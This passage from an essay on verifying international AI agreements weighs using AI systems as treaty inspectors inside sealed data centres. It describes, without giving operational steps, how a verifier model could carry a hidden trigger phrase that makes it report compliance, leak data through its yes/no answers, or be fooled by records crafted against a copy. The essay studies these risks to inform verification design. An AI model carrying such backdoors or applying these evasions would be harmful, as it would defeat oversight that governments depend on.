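Bucknall and colleagues suggest guarding against hidden flaws by developing verification tools in public and paying outsiders to find mistakes. The history of encryption gives this idea some support. In 2006 NIST published a standard containing a random number generator that the US National Security Agency had promoted. Because the standard was public, outside researchers were able to show the following year that whoever chose the generator's constants could have kept a secret key to it. But NIST kept the generator in the standard until 2014. The cryptographic weaknesses that AI companies disclosed in December 2026 were probably in methods that experts had studied openly for years, so public review may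 also miss flaws.

The ranking covers the technical risks of joint research, not whether governments want to cooperate or would install the resulting verifier in a military data centre. Joint research on verification would resemble the work of the Group of Scientific Experts, while a device that handled real secrets would face the same suspicions as the plutonium detector.

### An AI system as the verifier

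The plutonium detector could be fairly simple because the partners had reduced their question to a few measurements. An AI agreement may raise questions that no such measurement can answer, such as whether a training run is meant to produce a model that designs weapons. An AI system could instead read the code, data and records inside a sealed cluster and release only its conclusion. But engineers could not check that system as fully as a detector, whose circuits they can trace, because nobody can yet fully explain how the billions of numbers inside a large AI model produce its answers.

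This matters less for the host because a sealed cluster that releases only a yes or no limits what even a dishonest model could reveal. The operators can also erase the model's working memory after each check, which they cannot do with a human inspector.

Small leaks can still matter. A model that gives one yes-or-no answer a month can produce 4,096 different patterns in a year, enough to identify one building on a list of 4,096 if the model's makers had planned this in advance. But most of those patterns would require the model to report violations that hadn't happened, and the host would notice.

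The inspector's demand is much harder to meet. A state that helped train the verifier could teach it to report compliance whenever a certain phrase appeared in the records. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows about 10⁴⁷ ten-word phrases, so random testing would almost certainly never find a secret phrase of that length. Choosing between copies wouldn't help either, because every copy of a model contains the same numbers. Mathematical proof is not yet an alternative, because current methods for proving that AI systems behave as specified are inadequate for language models, according to Bucknall and colleagues.

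Giving both sides a copy of the model to examine would also let the inspected state practise on its copy until it found a way of writing its records that fooled the model. The same trick might then work at every data centre.

Supporters of an AI verifier can answer that governments cannot read a human inspector's mind either, and trust inspectors because of their training and record. An AI system could go through thousands of mock inspections in which the inspecting state had hidden violations for it to find, which would give it a longer record than any person has. But governments usually choose their own inspectors, which weakens the comparison. The United States would not rely on an inspector whom China had helped to raise and educate, however well that person did in training.

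Each state could therefore bring its own AI system. The two governments would build the sealed cluster together, and an American model and a Chinese model would examine the same records inside it. The United States would rely on its own model to catch Chinese violations, and China would rely on the cluster to keep the American model from revealing anything else. If the American model reported a violation, it would have to identify the record. A simple program or a joint team of people would then check that record, which would make a false accusation fairly easy to expose.

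This arrangement would meet both demands better than one shared model, but it would put the inspecting state's secrets at risk as well. For the best check, an American company would have to send one of its strongest models into a Chinese data centre, where China might try to steal it. Losing an older or openly published model would matter less, but China could practise deceiving it beforehand.
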